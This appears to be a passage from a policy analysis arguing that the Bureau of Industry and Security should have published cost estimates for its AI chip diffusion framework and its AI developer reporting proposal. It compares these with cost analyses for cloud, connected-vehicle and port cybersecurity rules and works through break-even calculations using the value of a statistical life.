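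Some of the best evidence is secret. If BIS published an estimate that a rule would stop 30,000 chips from passing through a particular port, smugglers would learn that the government was watching the port.

Analysis also takes time, and a request for cost data warns buyers that a control is coming. BIS made a similar argument about its 2022 chip rule, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

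Invented numbers can do harm. Suppose an analyst multiplies a 1 percent chance of a war by a cost of $10 trillion. The result, $100 billion, would justify almost any export control. With a 0.01 percent chance, the result would be $1 billion. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, but officials can cite either result as a finding. Leaving out the benefits can cause the opposite error. Companies can document their compliance costs, but nobody can observe the attacks that a rule prevents, so a reader who sees a cost estimate and no benefit estimate may conclude that the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

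Some harms are hard to price even with good data. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) quotes former OIRA head Cass Sunstein, who wrote in *Laws of Fear* that fear is "a real social cost". It also quotes Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of cost-benefit analysis, on how terrorism works through fear and demoralization. If they are right, a total of deaths and damaged property understates the harm from an attack. But Sunstein's book largely criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against serious dangers without waiting for proof, so it does not support omitting a cost-benefit analysis.

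### The case for counting what can be counted

Most of these objections apply only to benefits. An adversary's plans don't affect how many hours a server maker spends on certificates or what a cloud company pays to bring a data center up to the government's security standard. Lost sales are harder to estimate because they depend on foreign buyers and rival suppliers, but companies routinely forecast sales, and BIS could have asked for their forecasts.

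Secrecy would not have stopped BIS from giving OIRA a classified estimate of the benefits and publishing the costs. The stockpiling argument is stronger, but it applies only to advance notice. BIS could have released a cost estimate on the day a control took effect, or a few months later. For the framework, it could have published an analysis during the four months companies had before most of the requirements applied.

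Comparing two versions of a rule requires less information than judging whether to have the rule at all. The framework's exception for small orders, for example, covered direct sales but not sales through distributors. BIS could have let distributors use the exception if they supplied the same certificate from the final buyer. If this cheaper version had protected the chips about as well, it would have been better, and BIS could have determined that without putting a dollar value on the harm from a smuggled chip.

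A rule without published estimates is easy to issue, because officials have no number to defend, but it is also easy to drop. BIS abandoned the framework in May 2025 without estimating what companies would save. If BIS had published estimates of the framework's costs and benefits, supporters could have asked which ones it no longer believed. The rule might still have been dropped, since a new administration can reject its predecessor's estimates.

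### Three security rules with published costs

Each of these rules was meant to protect the country from hostile foreign governments or hackers, and the responsible agency published a count of firms and a cost estimate for each rule.

| | Identity checks for cloud customers | Connected vehicles | Port and ship cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | BIS | Coast Guard, part of Homeland Security |
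| Status and date | Proposed, January 2024 | Final, January 2025 | Final, January 2025 |
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | 27 to 215 | 2,075 vessel owners and 1,372 facility owners |
| Cost per year | $270,672 to $171.7 million | $160 million to $250 million | $138.7 million |
| Benefits | Described in words | Described in words | Described in words |
| Small firms | Analyzed | Analyzed | Analyzed |

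The Department of Commerce (2024), which includes BIS, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from the same executive order as BIS's reporting proposal. The department divided the companies' work into seven tasks and gave the hours and wages for each. For example, it expected a manager to spend 80 hours designing the identity checks at $118 an hour, or $9,440 in total.

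The highest cost estimate is more than 600 times the lowest, mainly because the department did not know how many companies sold cloud services. Its low count covered about 25 core providers. For the high count, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It also assumed that each company would open either 100 or 1,000 foreign accounts a year. Such a wide range is little help in deciding whether to adopt the rule, but it does show that the department first needed better estimates of the number of companies and foreign accounts.

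Publishing the inputs also lets readers catch mistakes. The Department of Commerce put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, with two employees each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs come to $1,023,000. The published total would be correct if each employee spent four hours per notification.

The department did not put a dollar value on the benefits. It wrote that attacks exploiting cloud services were hard to count because attackers hide their methods, and that it lacked the data to determine the monetary benefits precisely.

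The connected vehicles rule bars carmakers and importers from using certain communications hardware and driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. A foreign government could use such technology to steal data from American cars or control them remotely. BIS estimated that the proposed rule would affect $2.32 billion in parts and other inputs and reduce car sales by 26,000, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). OIRA put the final rule in its highest cost category.

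The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) agreed with commenters on that proposal that it had underestimated the time companies would need to understand the rule and trace their suppliers. It raised its estimate of the initial burden from 180–240 hours per company to 310–430, roughly doubling the hours for managers and lawyers and leaving those for engineers unchanged. It also dropped a requirement to submit detailed lists of components, which reduced the top estimate for later years from 500 hours to 300. Industry groups had made the same complaint about the reporting proposal's estimate of 5,000 hours, but BIS never revised it.

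Paperwork may also be only a small part of a rule's cost. After the first year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected each company to spend at most $48,400 a year on checking suppliers and filing declarations. For 215 companies, that comes to $10.4 million, or about 4 percent of the $250 million at the top of the cost range in GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), a report to Congress on the rule. If BIS had published only a paperwork estimate, as it did for the diffusion framework, it would have left out most of the cost.

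BIS told GAO that the benefits included a lower chance of a catastrophic attack, but GAO's report gives a dollar figure only for the costs.

The Coast Guard's rule sets minimum cybersecurity standards for American ships and port facilities. The agency could not estimate the cost of several requirements, such as separating old computer networks from each other, so it published a ranked list of the uncertainties that could make its total estimate too high or too low. It also calculated that the total would be $61.7 million lower if ship owners already had as much protection as port facilities.

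The U.S. Coast Guard also compared four policies on penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Requiring a test every five years would cost the industry about $11.2 million a year, and requiring one every year would cost $54.7 million. The agency chose the five-year schedule because it judged the cost of annual tests prohibitive. To make that choice, it only had to judge whether annual tests would prevent another $43.5 million of harm a year, not estimate the total value of preventing cyberattacks. It also cut required cybersecurity drills from four a year to two after companies complained about the burden. BIS could have compared quarterly and semi-annual reports from AI developers in the same way.

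The Coast Guard did not put a dollar value on the rule's benefits because it could not predict the number of attacks, the damage they would do, how many the rule would prevent, or what companies would have done without it. A break-even analysis is meant for this situation. The agency's discussion of benefits does not include one, but it contains the necessary figures. A 2017 cyberattack cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. The rule would cost $138.7 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one attack of that size every 26 months.

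That is a demanding target. The U.S. Coast Guard cites research that found 46 successful cyberattacks with a significant effect on the maritime industry worldwide between 2010 and 2020, or about four a year, but few of them can have cost $300 million. The rule is easier to justify if the losses include cargo delays and shortages further down the supply chain, which the $300 million figure excludes.

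These agencies had the same difficulty estimating benefits that BIS would have had for a chip control, and they still estimated the costs. The comparison is imperfect because the costs of a chip control depend more on how foreign buyers respond. But BIS had estimated the connected vehicles rule's effect on car sales, an effect that also depends on how buyers respond.

### Break-even for the reporting proposal

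The 5,000 hours came from BIS's own notice, which gave no wage. In the connected vehicles rule, BIS used an average of $161.33 an hour for a manager, an engineer and a lawyer, a rate that evidently includes benefits and overhead. At that wage, the reporting proposal would have cost companies

$$5{,}000 \times \$161.33 = \$806{,}650\ \text{a year}.$$

To compare this with a danger to life, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's value for 2023 was $13.2 million. Using a round $13 million, the proposal would break even if it prevented

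$$\frac{806{,}650}{13{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.062\ \text{deaths a year},$$

or one death every 16 years.

That leaves out the cost to the government. BIS expected to spend about $1.3 million a year on reviewing filings under the connected vehicles rule. If the AI reports had needed a similar staff, the total would have been $2.1 million a year, and the proposal would have had to prevent one death every six years to break even.

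The government can bear a large share of a reporting program's cost. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed that companies in critical industries report cyberattacks to it. According to Utility Dive, CISA expected the program to cover up to 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

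The method can also compare versions of the reporting proposal. Semi-annual reports would have taken up to 2,500 fewer hours a year than quarterly reports, a saving of about $403,000. Quarterly reports would therefore have justified their extra cost if getting information sooner prevented one death every 32 years.

### Break-even for the diffusion framework

No outside group published a net dollar cost for the framework. The closest figure is the $33 billion to $95 billion of planned data centers that the framework might have affected through 2027, based on data from SemiAnalysis and CSIS. The framework's cost is the loss from relocated and canceled projects, which is much smaller.

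A low estimate of this loss is 1 percent of the $33 billion, which is $330 million over three years, or $110 million a year. A high estimate is 10 percent of the $95 billion, which is about $3.2 billion a year over the same period. Both percentages are assumptions. The high estimate is 29 times the low one because it uses both a higher percentage and a higher spending figure. The low estimate is below the $200 million threshold that applied to the most costly class of rules in January 2025, but above the current $100 million threshold.

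The last column of the table gives the same results for a single disaster that kills 10,000 people, which would be a loss of $130 billion at $13 million per death.

| Rule and cost assumed | Cost per year | Deaths it must prevent per year | Or the cut it must make in the yearly chance of a disaster killing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting proposal, companies' time only | $806,650 | 0.062 | 1 in 161,000 |
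| Reporting proposal, with government staff | $2.1 million | 0.16 | 1 in 62,000 |
| Reporting proposal, ten times the hours, with government staff | $9.4 million | 0.72 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Diffusion framework, low | $110 million | 8.5 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Diffusion framework, high | $3.2 billion | 244 | 1 in 41 |

The reporting proposal would need to achieve very little to justify its cost, even if BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten. At the low cost estimate, the framework would have to lower the yearly chance of such a disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a supporter could reasonably believe. At the high estimate, it would have to lower that chance by about 2.4 points. Anyone who thinks the chance was below 2.4 percent a year to begin with would then have to conclude that preventing this kind of disaster could not by itself justify the framework's cost. A more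 accurate cost estimate would therefore have been worthwhile even if the benefit remained a matter of judgment.

### What the example assumes

Counting deaths works less well for the framework than for the reporting proposal. BIS warned that stolen models could help terrorists, but much of the framework's purpose was to preserve an American lead in AI and keep chips from China's military, and the value of a statistical life does not measure a shift in military power.

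Another way to judge the framework is by its cost per chip kept out of China. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate was that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. If the framework had halved that number, it would have cost about $1,600 per chip kept out at the low cost estimate and $45,000 at the high one. A smuggled chip sold for about $50,000 in one reported deal. Officials could then decide whether stopping a chip was worth the cost without estimating the chance of a war. However, the halving is a guess, and smugglers might have found other routes.

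The result also depends on which harm the cost is compared with. The Congressional Research Service's brief on the CISA proposal, *CIRCIA*, mentions that cybercrime cost the United States an estimated $450 billion or more in 2024. The proposal would cost about $236 million a year on average, so it would break even by preventing one dollar in every 1,900 of that loss. Almost any rule can look worthwhile when compared with a large enough harm. A useful comparison would count only losses from attacks that the reports could help prevent, which is a much smaller and less certain number.

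The example also leaves out the risk that the companies' reports would leak. Even the small added risk assumed earlier would cost $1 million a year, which is more than the cost of the companies' time.

Above all, the example assumes that collecting information changes what someone does. The proposal required reports but gave BIS no new power to stop a training run or make a developer improve its security. To prevent an attack, a report would have to contain a warning that the government did not already have, and someone would have to notice it and act effectively in time. The duty to report might also lead the company to test its models more carefully and act before the government did.

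Suppose that without the rule there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a covered model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. At $13 million per death, the expected loss is $13 million a year. Suppose also that the reports have a 20 percent chance of revealing the danger, officials have a 25 percent chance of acting on it, and their action has a 50 percent chance of preventing the attack. The reports would then prevent

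$$0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 2.5\%$$

of the expected loss, worth $325,000 a year. That is less than half of what the companies would spend. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the same reports would be worth $3.25 million a year and would cover both the companies' time and the government's staff. If neither officials nor companies did anything differently because of the reports, the benefit would be zero however many people the attack killed.
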